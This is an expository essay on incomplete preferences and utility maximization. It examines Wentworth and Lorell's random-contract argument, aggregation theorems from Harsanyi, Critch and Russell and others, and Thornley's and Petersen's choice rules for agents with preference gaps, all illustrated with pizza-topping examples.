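The contract in the example produces preferences of this kind whichever way the draw goes. If David's waiver takes effect, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy above mushroom. If it doesn't, the committee prefers both pepperoni and anchovy to mushroom and will not swap either for the other, which fits a utility function on which the two are tied. Wentworth and Lorell allow their utility maximizers to refuse swaps between tied options. They think this doesn't matter in practice, since one can assume that the agent needs a small incentive to trade.

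That assumption matters if the menu gets longer. Suppose it also includes "anchovy plus a dollar", and David would still refuse to give up plain anchovy for pepperoni, while John would refuse to give up pepperoni for anchovy plus a dollar. The committee prefers anchovy plus a dollar to plain anchovy and has a gap between pepperoni and each of them. Its preferences are strongly incomplete again, and there may be another contract to sign. Any gap that persists after a slight improvement to one of the options, as Thornley's gaps are meant to, becomes strong incompleteness once the improved option is on the menu. So the contract argument applies in full to Thornley's agents, because they can't have only the harmless kind of gap.

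### The claim that only utility maximizers are stable

From these two results, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. A committee with such preferences can improve its prospects by signing a contract, and this incentive disappears only when its preferences fit a utility function. They summarize the conclusion as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

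They admit that they haven't shown which preferences a committee will end up with when it has many overlapping gaps. The contract in the example is only one of many that would help both men. John would prefer the one in which both waive outright, and David would prefer one in which his own waiver is less likely to take effect. Wentworth and Lorell treat the choice as a bargaining problem. They assume that the members can sign any contract they like and that the set of possible contracts is compact, so the members can't keep finding slightly better contracts forever without reaching a best one. Under these assumptions, they think the committee could end up with a dominated contract only if bargaining breaks down.

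The example contract is not dominated. If David's utilities count double, pepperoni and anchovy both score 7 and mushroom scores 4, and the contract makes mushroom as rare as the offers allow. No other contract can therefore help one man without hurting the other. (How the members' utilities come to have such weights is a question for bargaining theory.)

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that a committee can sign the random contract and still miss sure gains, since the draw may leave one of the vetoes in place. That is true, but the argument requires only that some contract be better than keeping the vetoes. If a contract better than the random one is available, the committee can sign that instead.

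The argument does not establish that strong incompleteness always leaves the members with something to gain. The case of the irreversible swap shows this, and whether the members can gain also depends on what they know when they sign.

### What the members foresee

In Wentworth and Lorell's model, the members judge each offer by the topping it brings and ignore later offers, yet they sign a contract solely because of how it affects later offers. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistently myopic". If the contract helped only because the members were shortsighted, members who looked ahead would have no use for it.

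Looking ahead doesn't change the final odds in the three-topping example. With one offer still to come, holding mushroom is worth 7/3 to John and 4/3 to David, because they may yet get pepperoni. Pepperoni is worth 3 to John and 2 to David, so they still accept it. John still refuses anchovy because he knows it is David's favorite and David would never give it up. John and David would therefore still gain 1/6 each by signing.

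Looking ahead matters more when accepting one swap rules out another. Wentworth and Lorell mention that moving probability from A to B may change how often other options occur. They expect this change to be good on balance if each member values an option for what it may lead to (its *instrumental* value) as well as for how much they like it. If members ignore instrumental value, the recipe can leave a member worse off.

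To see this, add olives, which John rates at 7 and David at 1.5. Both prefer olives to mushroom, and the committee has a gap between olives and each of pepperoni and anchovy. Keep the even start between mushroom and anchovy and the two offers, but let each offer name one of the four toppings with equal chance. The recipe then has John always waive and David waive with a chance of 5/8, which leaves anchovy's frequency unchanged. In thirty-seconds, the final odds are:

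| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Olives | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| The recipe | 1 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Waivers on the last offer only | 2 | 8 | 6 | 16 |

The pair now gets olives less often because, once they have gone from mushroom to anchovy, David would veto a switch to olives. John loses 1/32 overall, even though he gets mushroom less often and pepperoni more often.

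The last row of the table shows a fix. If the waivers apply only to the last offer, they can't disturb later swaps. John always waives, David waives with a chance of 1/2, and the only change is that a probability of 2/32 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, so each man gains 1/16. This works for any three strongly incomplete options as long as there is a known last offer, that offer could be either B or C, and the committee could be holding either A or C when it arrives. This is probably the simplest proof that a beneficial contract exists.

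It covers only the last offer, though. Before that, each member's view of a topping depends on how many offers are left, so a committee might reasonably be willing to swap mushroom for anchovy on Tuesday but not on Monday. Wentworth and Lorell say that the members should probably commit to a policy rather than a fixed ranking of toppings. If so, the committee maximizes something that depends on the time as well as the topping, rather than a utility function over toppings alone.

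### What the members already know

New information raises a similar issue. John and David might learn, for example, that fewer vegetarians than they expected are offering sausage for mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a contract can allow for this if it is a policy.

A policy can't help if the members learn the information before they sign. In the three-topping example, suppose John and David know which topping they are starting with. If it is mushroom, John would lose 11/27 of a point under the contract and David would gain 19/27. If it is anchovy, David would lose 10/27 and John would gain 20/27. Whoever stood to lose would refuse to sign, even though each man's average gain across the two cases is 1/6 of a point.

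Changing the contract doesn't help either. If they start with anchovy, David already has his favorite of the three, so any change leaves him worse off. If they start with mushroom, accepting anchovy always leaves John worse off. Even if David promises to accept pepperoni afterwards, the chance of getting it is only 1/3, so anchovy is worth at most 5/3 to John, while keeping the mushroom is worth 7/3. The committee's preferences are as incomplete as before, but it has nothing to gain by completing them.

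So the members have to commit while they are still uncertain about where they will start, or expect to play many times from different starting points. The timing of the vote was worth almost a million dollars to Soares's Alice and Bob for the same reason. The members also need to agree roughly on which offers are likely, since otherwise there may be no odds that both find attractive.

### Three ways to end up with complete preferences

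Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of subagents has an incentive to sign contracts, and that a single system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to precommit or modify itself. They also mention that a designer, evolution or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training) could change an agent's preferences from outside. The contract's arithmetic is the same in each case, but the reasons for expecting anyone to adopt it are quite different.

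The argument is most convincing when the members are real people. John and David each know what they want, and each gains by signing the contract. Soares expected such people to make side deals, and Wentworth and Lorell add that a third party could arrange the contract and keep part of the gains. They challenge economists to explain why, if markets don't act like a single agent, nobody is getting rich by selling the contracts that would make them do so. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* imagined an entrepreneur offering a deal to Bay Area residents who all veto each other's building projects. Each resident would promise not to veto certain projects with some probability.

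Real members also keep their own utilities after signing. If the draw leaves David with his veto, John is worse off and will look for a way out. So this route depends on enforcement, on whether the contract is worth the effort of negotiating it, and on whether the members can find one they all consider fair.

**Precommitment or self-modification by one agent.** A single agent with gaps in its preferences has no members to sign a contract, but it doesn't need any, because the contract depends only on the agent's own preferences. It therefore doesn't matter that committees of different sizes can represent the same agent. If the agent prefers one gamble to another whenever the first stochastically dominates the second, it prefers the random contract to its current way of choosing. It could make the draw once, adopt the resulting ranking and follow it from then on. Unlike John, it would have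 no reason to regret an unlucky draw, because it would no longer have its old preferences.

*Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that a decision-maker who systematically randomizes between options it can't compare may lose money through a chain of decisions, and that it can avoid the losses by deliberately selecting one of the options. The contract is safe from this because it only ever opens the route from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, never the route back. The agent could even make a new draw each time it is offered pepperoni for anchovy, and in the example it would get the same odds by accepting about 63% of the time. But a single draw, unlike repeated draws, gives the agent a settled ranking of the two toppings, which makes it a utility maximizer.

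It's less clear that a single agent needs to change its preferences, since one that can plan both swaps together might get the pepperoni anyway. But it may have little reason to resist the change. Thornley points out in the comments that an agent that prefers x to y will usually try to keep that preference, because losing it might lead the agent to choose y. By contrast, filling a gap in its preferences doesn't make the agent choose anything it currently disprefers. He called this a serious limitation of his proposal and was not sure he could overcome it. One idea he planned to explore was training agents to care about keeping their current pattern of preferences.

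Reshaping by an outside process fits the model best in one respect. The agent can be shortsighted when it trades without inconsistency, because a far-sighted designer chooses its preferences beforehand. A training process also averages over many starting points, so it doesn't face the problem of already knowing which topping the agent holds.

However, the outside process has its own standard of success, and the contract's guarantee that both members gain matters only if that standard reflects what both members want. Suppose a designer scores pepperoni at 2, mushroom at 1 and anchovy at 0. The designer will do best with an agent that never trades for anchovy and always trades it away, no matter how much worse off this leaves David. No random draw is needed, since the designer's scores already rank every pair. The agent's preferences become complete because the designer's are, without any trade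 between the members.

Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might want to complete a shortsighted agent's preferences, but he gives two reasons not to read much into this. First, it doesn't support the usual claim that advanced agents will notice their own losses and change themselves. Second, the designers are people, who can decide, as he has, that they want the preferences left incomplete. He leaves open whether training by gradient descent would interfere with that.

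He also argues that completing the preferences may not help even by the designer's own standards. Suppose a designer expects one of two situations, with equal chance. In both, the agent chooses between mushroom and anchovy. In the first, if it takes the anchovy, it can then swap it for pepperoni. In the second, if it takes the mushroom, it can then swap it for anchovy with extra cheese, which it prefers to plain anchovy. If the agent takes mushroom with probability p, the chance that it misses a pizza it prefers to the one it chose is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. Committing the agent to always take mushroom, or always take anchovy, therefore doesn't lower this chance. If the situations had chances of 60% and 40%, always taking anchovy would lower it only to 40%.

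The calculation is right, but it counts only how often the agent's first choice is a mistake. An agent that flips a coin at every gap also fails to make the second swap half the time, so it finishes with plain mushroom or plain anchovy three times in four. Suppose the designer instead flips a coin once to decide whether the agent ranks pepperoni above anchovy above mushroom, or extra-cheese anchovy above mushroom above plain anchovy. The agent then finishes with plain mushroom or plain anchovy only half the time, and is still as likely to finish with mushroom or pepperoni as with either kind of anchovy. So a random completion can help even where Thornley's count doesn't change. But an agent that kept its gaps and always made the second swap would do equally well, so the example gives the designer a reason to change how the agent chooses, but no particular reason to remove its gaps.

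## Theorems on when bargains add up to one utility function

The random contract that John and David signed maximizes John's utility plus twice David's. Two theorems explain why weighted sums like this one come up whenever a group bargains well. One covers groups that already have complete preferences, and the other covers plans for which no alternative is better for every member. The two theorems give the same result when the members share the same beliefs about probabilities. When their beliefs differ, a committee can adopt a complete plan at the outset and still not maximize any fixed utility function over outcomes.

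### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups that choose between gambles. Suppose that the group and each of its members have complete preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. Some of the weights may be negative under these conditions alone, as Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) point out in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*. If the group also likes one gamble at least as much as another whenever every member does, no weight needs to be negative.

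To see why, describe each gamble by two numbers, John's expected utility and David's. If two gambles have the same two numbers, both men are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on these two numbers. Mixing two gambles averages John's, David's and the group's expected utilities in the same proportions. The group's expected utility must then be a weighted sum of John's and David's, plus a constant, because no other function of the two numbers averages this way.

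This leaves a group very little freedom, since one compromise settles all the others. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, give an example with two people who both rate $0 at 0 and $1,000 at 1. One rates $200 at 0.2 and $500 at 0.5, and the other rates them at 0.4 and 0.75. Suppose the pair settle on 0.55 for $500, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They must then rate $200 at 0.24. If they choose 0.32 instead, compare these two gambles:

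| | One person | The other | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of $500 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 75% chance of $200, 12% chance of $1,000 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Each of them prefers the top gamble, but as a pair they would choose the bottom one.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group's preferences are complete from the start, so it doesn't show that a committee with vetoes will turn into a utility maximizer. It shows which completions are possible if the committee wants to rank every gamble and respect its members' unanimous preferences. The only choice left is how to weight the members' utilities, which the theorem doesn't determine.

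### Why undominated plans maximize a weighted sum

The other theorem doesn't assume that the group has preferences of its own. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell 2017) prove a version for two people who build a machine to act for both of them. They show that if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other, the machine's plan maximizes some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities.

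Each possible plan can be plotted as a point, with John's expected utility on one axis and David's on the other. If the men can toss a coin at the outset to decide between two plans, they can also reach every point on the line between those plans, so the achievable points form a convex set. If a plan is undominated, no achievable point lies in the quadrant above and to the right of it, where both men do better. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. Here the line passes through the undominated plan, with every achievable point on it or on the other side from the quadrant, and its slope gives the weights.

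The theorem fails without the coin toss. Suppose there are three plans, worth 4 to John and 0 to David, 0 to John and 4 to David, and 1.5 to each. Without randomization, the third plan is undominated, but it maximizes no weighted sum of their utilities. If one man's utility has more weight, the plan that gives him 4 scores higher, and at equal weights the first two plans each score 4 while the third scores 3. With randomization, a fair toss between the first two plans gives each man 2 on average, so the third plan is dominated. Wentworth and Lorell allow their members to sign random contracts, so the theorem applies to their case.

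Conversely, a plan that maximizes a weighted sum is undominated if both weights are positive. If David's weight is zero, the plan might waste something that David wants and John doesn't care about. Critch avoids this problem by calling a plan Pareto optimal unless some other plan is better for both people.

### Where the weights in the pizza contracts come from

In the first pizza example, the pair start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal chance, and get two random offers. For any weights, the best plan is to rank the toppings by their weighted scores and end up with the highest-ranked one that comes along. John's weight is 1, and all the other figures in the table are in eighteenths:

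| David's weight | Ranking | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | 7 | 10 | 1 | 45 | 30 |
| Between ½ and 2 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | 1 | 10 | 7 | 39 | 42 |
| Above 2 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | 1 | 3 | 14 | 25 | 49 |

With their vetoes, John gets 32 and David gets 41, so David would refuse the plan in the top row and John would refuse the one in the bottom row. When David's weight is exactly ½ or 2, two rankings tie, and the men can draw lots between them. The undominated contracts that leave neither man worse off than his veto does run from 39.5 for John and 41 for David, through the middle row, to 32 for John and 45.5 for David. Every contract in this range maximizes a weighted sum in which David's weight is between ½ and 2. The vetoes therefore limit the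 weights that bargaining can produce, but still allow a wide range of them.

The random contract gives John 35 and David 44, which puts it between the middle and bottom rows, where David's weight is 2. In the second example, the pair start with anchovy only a quarter of the time, and John's waiver is the random one. The contract then maximizes twice John's utility plus David's. With those weights, pepperoni scores 8 and mushroom and anchovy both score 5, so the best plan is to get pepperoni as often as possible. The contract does this because the pair take pepperoni whenever either offer includes it.

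John and David have the same tastes in both examples, but the weights are reversed. A plan that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities can randomize only between options that tie. When David's waiver is random, the plan randomizes between anchovy and pepperoni, which tie if his utility counts double. When John's waiver is random, it randomizes between mushroom and anchovy, which tie if John's utility counts double. The men's initial expectations determine whose waiver has to be random, so the weights depend on their expectations as well as their tastes.

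This creates a problem for a pair that bargain over one game at a time. Suppose John and David will play one of these two games, with equal chance, and have signed the random contract for each. Both would do better on average by waiving both vetoes outright in both games. John would gain 4/18 of a point in the first game and lose 4/36 in the second, while David would lose 2/18 in the first and gain 8/36 in the second, so each man gains 1/18 of a point on average. The new plan maximizes a single weighted sum of their utilities across both games (equal weights will do), while the two separate contracts used different weights. A committee therefore has a reason to settle on one set of weights if it bargains over everything at once, but it may never do so if it makes each deal separately, even if every deal is undominated on its own.

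### Compromises between pairs

A committee of two has only one relative weight to settle. For larger committees, Baucells and Shapley (2008) showed in *Multiperson utility* that agreements between pairs can be enough to settle the weights, without all the members bargaining together. Their result relies on the *extended Pareto rule*, which applies to any two groups with no members in common. If both groups like X at least as much as Y, the combined group must too. If one of them also strictly prefers X, the combined group must strictly prefer X.

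The theorem assumes that each member's preferences over gambles are complete and meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions. A group's preferences also meet those other conditions but may be incomplete, although every pair of members can reach a complete ranking. The utility functions of any three members must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the other two, even with negative weights and an added constant. Under these assumptions, every group has complete preferences, and its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' functions. In a committee of n members, n − 1 pairwise agreements determine all the weights, as long as they link all the members, directly or through others. A committee of ten therefore needs nine agreements, though it contains 45 pairs.

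Suppose Carol joins John and David, and rates cheese at 0, mushroom at 1, anchovy at 2, pepperoni at 3 and sausage at 4. Baucells and Sarin suggest that a pair can reach an agreement by taking some outcome between the best and the worst and deciding what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, is equally good. John thinks anchovy is as good as a 1/4 chance of sausage, David thinks it is as good as a 3/4 chance, and Carol thinks it is as good as a 1/2 chance. Suppose John and David settle on 1/2, which gives them equal weights, and David and Carol settle on 2/3, which gives David twice Carol's weight.

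The trio isn't assumed to have complete preferences, so it might have several utility functions to satisfy at once. Each must be a weighted sum of Carol's function and the one John and David agreed on, because the trio has to respect any preference that the pair shares with Carol. John and David therefore have equal weights. By the same argument, each must also be a weighted sum of John's function and the one David and Carol agreed on, so David has twice Carol's weight. Only weights in the ratio 2:2:1 for John, David and Carol meet both requirements, so the trio has just one utility function and its preferences are complete. Dividing by the total weight gives utilities of 2.6 for pepperoni, 2 for anchovy and 1.4 for mushroom.

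John and Carol never had to negotiate. If they did, the extended Pareto rule would require them to give John twice Carol's weight, which makes anchovy as good as a 1/3 chance of sausage. Baucells and Sarin compare this to currency markets, where the dollar-euro and euro-yen rates determine the dollar-yen rate.

Here the members' gaps disappear without anyone trading vetoes, but the theorem assumes that any two members can compare their utilities and reach a compromise, and doesn't explain why they would, whereas in the contract argument each member signs because they expect to gain. It is also unclear whether real groups would end up with the same weights if different pairs negotiated, which Baucells and Sarin treat as an empirical question.

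Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, showed that the agreements can be within groups larger than pairs. It is enough that some groups have complete preferences, together include every member, and are all linked by chains in which each group shares a member with the next. In their example with seven members, the groups are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 7}. A member who belongs to two groups provides an exchange rate between their weights. If John, David and Carol have weights of 2, 2 and 1, and Carol, Erin and Frank have weights of 1, 3 and 2, then all five have weights of 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2.

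In return, Baucells and Samet need a stronger condition on tastes. For each member, there must be two gambles that the member has a preference between and everyone else is indifferent between. This is equivalent to all the members' utility functions being linearly independent, rather than just any three of them, so there must be more outcomes than members. With five toppings, at most four members can meet the condition. Baucells and Samet show that the condition can't just be dropped by constructing a four-member case in which groups {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} both have complete preferences but the whole group's preferences have gaps. Neither theorem covers an agent whose preferences over gambles can be represented only by an infinite committee.

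### When members disagree about probabilities

So far, everyone has agreed about the probabilities. But John and David may disagree about tomorrow's offers, or about something unrelated to pizza. Suppose John thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and David thinks it is 0.2.

Suppose John puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and David puts it at 0.2. One bet affects only John, who gains one point of utility if it rains and loses four if it doesn't. John is indifferent to this bet, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4, and David doesn't care about it. If the group respects their shared indifference, gives John any weight, and maximizes the expected value of a single utility function, it has to put the chance of rain at 0.8. A second bet affects only David, who gains four points if it rains and loses one if it doesn't. By the same reasoning, if David has any weight, the group has to put the chance of rain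 at 0.2. It can't do both, so one of the men must have no weight.

This is a simple case of a result that economists and statisticians have proved in several forms. Danan and colleagues credit versions to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), to Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) and to Mongin (1995), among others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes the outcome in Hylland and Zeckhauser's work and in Mongin's as a dictatorship, because the group has to adopt one member's preferences. The result holds only if the members' tastes differ enough for bets like these to exist.

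One might blame the requirement that the group respect every unanimous preference. Suppose a reform would give Ann 30 points and cost her colleague 70 if one event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. If Ann thinks the event has a 0.8 chance and her colleague thinks it has a 0.2 chance, each expects to gain 10 points, so both support the reform. But they lose 40 points between them whether or not the event happens. The payoffs come from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), which uses the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement that arises only because people disagree both about the facts and about what they want.

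A social planner may have good reason to ignore such an agreement, but Ann and her colleague both want the reform and can sign a contract without a planner's approval. An account of what committees will do therefore has to allow for deals like this one.

### Letting the group keep some gaps

Another response is to let the group's preferences be incomplete, which works well when the members agree about probabilities. Danan and colleagues extended Harsanyi's theorem to groups with incomplete preferences, and found that such a group has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of the members' own. If the members' own preferences are complete, a range of weightings determines the group's preferences. That range includes every possible weighting when every member has a veto, and only one when the group maximizes a single utility function.

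Many groups fall in between. Suppose John's weight is 1 and the group can't decide where David's should be between 1 and 3. Anchovy beats mushroom at every weight in that range, so the group will swap mushroom for anchovy. But pepperoni beats anchovy only when David's weight is below 2, so the group still has no preference between those two. John has in effect given up his veto, while David has kept his. The theorem allows this halfway position, so the group has a reason to leave it only if it expects a further gain.

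The theorem also covers members who have gaps themselves, such as married couples on a board. The group may then have complete preferences even though none of its members do. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) adds a second principle, that the group shouldn't count X as at least as good as Y if no member does. If the group follows this principle and respects unanimous preferences, and all its members have the same gaps, the group must have those gaps too. This result assumes that everyone agrees that one particular outcome is better than another. Respecting unanimous preferences isn't enough to preserve a gap that every member shares, so something like the second principle is needed.

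Gaps in the group's preferences help less when members disagree about probabilities. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) considers people who each have one utility function and a range of probabilities they find plausible. Each person prefers one policy to another only if it is better at every probability in their range, and the group works the same way. If the group respects all unanimous preferences, its range must lie inside the range of every member who has any weight. Suppose the French government puts the chance of severe warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. A European body that gives weight to both has to use probabilities between 40% and 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the ranges would not overlap, and the body would have to give one government no weight. If each member has a single probability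 and no two agree, the group must copy one member's preferences, even though it is allowed to have gaps.

Nakamura shows that letting people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others doesn't help. Unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible, someone still gets no weight, however slight the disagreement.

Danan and colleagues avoid the problem by respecting unanimous preferences only where the members have the same tastes over the outcomes at stake. The European body could then use any probabilities from 10% to 60%, even if the two governments' ranges don't overlap. It could also ignore a bet between John and David, who want opposite outcomes.

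Differing beliefs cause trouble only when a committee with vetoes tries to replace its members with one utility function and one shared set of beliefs, because until then each member uses its own probabilities. Members with different beliefs can still trade away their vetoes, but the resulting committee differs from that single agent.

### Weights that follow the better forecaster

The proof that an undominated plan maximizes a weighted sum still works when each member's expected utility uses that member's own probabilities. Critch and Russell showed that at each point in such a plan, an action's value to each person is calculated from that person's own beliefs, and each person's original weight is multiplied by the probability that person had given to everything observed so far.

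Suppose John and David start with equal weights and have to plan today what to do tomorrow if it rains and what to do if it's dry. John thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, and David thinks it is 0.2. When they choose a pizza for a rainy day, only the rain terms of their expected utilities matter, and in those John's utility is multiplied by 0.8 and David's by 0.2. So John's weight is four times David's if it rains, and the reverse is true if it's dry.

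Suppose tomorrow's choice is between mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. After rain, the plan picks pepperoni, which scores 3 + 2/4 = 3.5, against 2.25 for mushroom and 1.75 for anchovy. After a dry day, it picks anchovy, which scores 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, against 11 for pepperoni and 6 for mushroom. This amounts to a bet on the weather, though neither man cares about the weather itself. John expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 from the plan and David expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. If they ignored the weather and tossed a coin between pepperoni and anchovy, John would expect 2 and David 2.5.

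Two people with different beliefs can both prefer a bet to anything a robot would do if it maximized a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell prove this with an example in which two people own a robot that will divide a cake. Each person gets 30 points from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. One is 90% sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points. With fixed weights, the robot splits the cake if each person's weight is less than twice the other's, so each gets 20 points. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, that person gets the whole cake whatever its color. At exactly two to one, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to the favored person, but the other person never gets more than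 half, even if the robot uses the color to break the tie.

The weights can shift drastically if the disagreement lasts. Suppose John and David give the same forecasts for ten days, and it rains on eight of them. Each rainy day multiplies John's relative weight by four and each dry day divides it by four, so he ends with 4,096 times David's weight. David accepted this plan only because he expected mostly dry days. Critch and Russell note that the benefits depend on both people still being willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled, a problem that also arises when John regrets a random draw that went against him. They also assume that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. People who learn that someone else's forecast is very different from their own may well change their minds, and they would then have less to bet on.

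If the members share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same amount. Their relative weights stay fixed, and the plan maximizes one fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If the members have different beliefs but the same tastes, the better forecaster gains weight, but this is ordinary Bayesian updating between two hypotheses, and the committee maximizes the utility function that its members share. The committee lacks a fixed utility function only if its members differ in both beliefs and tastes.

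This matters for Wentworth and Lorell's claim because the uncertainty in their game is about offers. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, their best contract will give more weight to whoever predicted the offers better. When they sign, the contract settles every choice they might face and they have nothing left to gain by trading, so in that sense their preferences are complete. But whether they would swap pepperoni for anchovy depends on which offers have already come in, even when those offers no longer affect anything else, so no fixed utility function over toppings fits their behavior.

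One can still describe the committee as a single maximizer by changing what counts as an outcome. Critch and Russell show that the committee's plan is the one a single agent would choose if it thought a coin toss had decided whether John's or David's beliefs were true, and cared about John's utility in the first case and David's in the second. This is a proper utility function, and it limits what the committee can do because the forecasts determine how far each observation moves the weights. But it depends on whose beliefs are true as well as on the pizza they get, so someone who had watched the committee only on rainy days would be wrong about what it does on dry ones.

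How much this weakens the claim depends on who the members are. People who bargain with one another often have different beliefs, so a couple or a board may be fully committed to one plan while its priorities keep changing. The subagents of a single agent with gaps in its preferences usually share one set of forecasts. If the gaps come from not knowing which probabilities to use, the subagents have different forecasts but the same tastes. In either case, the weights give no reason to expect the agent's completed preferences to drift. The original conclusion, a fixed utility function over outcomes, is therefore better supported for a single agent that does complete its preferences than for a group of people.

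## Choosing whole plans instead of trading vetoes

The contract helps because it allows the trades from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, which John's and David's vetoes block. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that an agent with preference gaps can make those trades without a contract. He thinks the loss comes from a *myopic* veto rule, under which the agent compares each swap with what it holds and ignores the swaps that may follow. An agent that compares whole sequences of trades can keep its gaps and still avoid the loss.

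He argues against the familiar claim that an advanced AI will pursue dominated strategies if it doesn't maximize expected utility, and that it will notice this and change itself until it does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish this, because it has nothing to do with losses. The claim also requires that an agent with gaps in its preferences will do badly by those preferences, which money pump arguments are supposed to show.

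### Ruling out sequences of trades

Thornley calls his alternative the Caprice Rule, after Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It then picks any remaining sequence, possibly at random. Such an agent never settles on an option when it prefers one it turned down earlier or one it knows it can still get.

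These are the possible results of the two topping money pumps:

| | Refuse the first swap | Accept only the first | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with pepperoni, get offers of anchovy and then mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Start with mushroom, get offers of anchovy and then pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

In both rows, the agent drops only the sequence that ends in mushroom, because it could have had pepperoni. If it starts with pepperoni, it can keep the pepperoni or take the anchovy, but after taking the anchovy it has to refuse the mushroom. If it starts with mushroom, it has to take the anchovy, and can then keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni.

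The second row shows how the rule differs from a contract. An agent that takes the anchovy and keeps it has not acted against its own preferences, since it has a preferential gap between anchovy and mushroom. If the agent is really John and David, John still needs David's promise, so the rule suits a single agent better than a group of people.

An agent that can see which trades are coming never has to act against its preferences to follow the rule, as long as its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule excludes Y because the agent prefers X to Y. Following the rule would go against its preferences only if it also preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to both, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

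Thornley argues that if the agent can't see the later trades, missing the pepperoni won't push it to change its preferences, because it doesn't know that it missed anything. He compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Either way, the agent has no reason of its own to complete its preferences. The only remaining case is a far-sighted designer who shapes a shortsighted agent.

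One commenter objected that the rule completes the agent's preferences over time. An agent that gives up pepperoni for anchovy must refuse mushroom from then on, so it behaves as though it preferred anchovy to mushroom. Thornley agreed that this happens, but replied that the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

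### Trades that may never come

Wentworth's main objection was that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades will come. When someone offers him and Lorell anchovy for their mushroom, they don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy. He thought that rules like Thornley's exploit the small decision trees that philosophers use as examples, and that such trees are a poor model of real environments. He also noted that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent to completing its preferences, so it has no reason to keep them incomplete.

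Thornley replied that the agent can apply the rule to gambles. Suppose the pair have a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni. If they take the anchovy and plan to swap it for pepperoni when they can, John expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 and David expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5. Keeping the mushroom gives them 2 and 1, so the plan is as good for John and better for David, and the rule excludes keeping the mushroom. If the chance of the offer is only 40%, John expects 1.8 from the plan, which is less than the 2 he gets from the mushroom. The plan is still better for David, so there is a gap between the two options and either is acceptable.

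This answers the objection about unknown trades, but the agent now compares expected utilities, whereas in the money pumps it compares toppings. So it needs a view about when one gamble is better than another, and its preferences between toppings don't fully determine that view.

### Petersen's rule for plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves general results for a similar rule. He builds on Strong Maximality, a choice rule that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option that it strictly disprefers to some other option. It then eliminates any remaining option if it is exactly indifferent between that option and one it has already eliminated. (The second step makes a difference only if the agent's preferences aren't transitive.) Bradley showed that this always leaves the agent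 something to choose if and only if its preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, meaning that they contain no cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers one of them to the next. This condition is weaker than transitivity.

Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, applies this to plans. The agent may follow any strongly maximal plan still open to it, as long as no earlier alternative is strictly preferred to that plan. So an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has given up pepperoni for anchovy can't then trade anchovy for mushroom.

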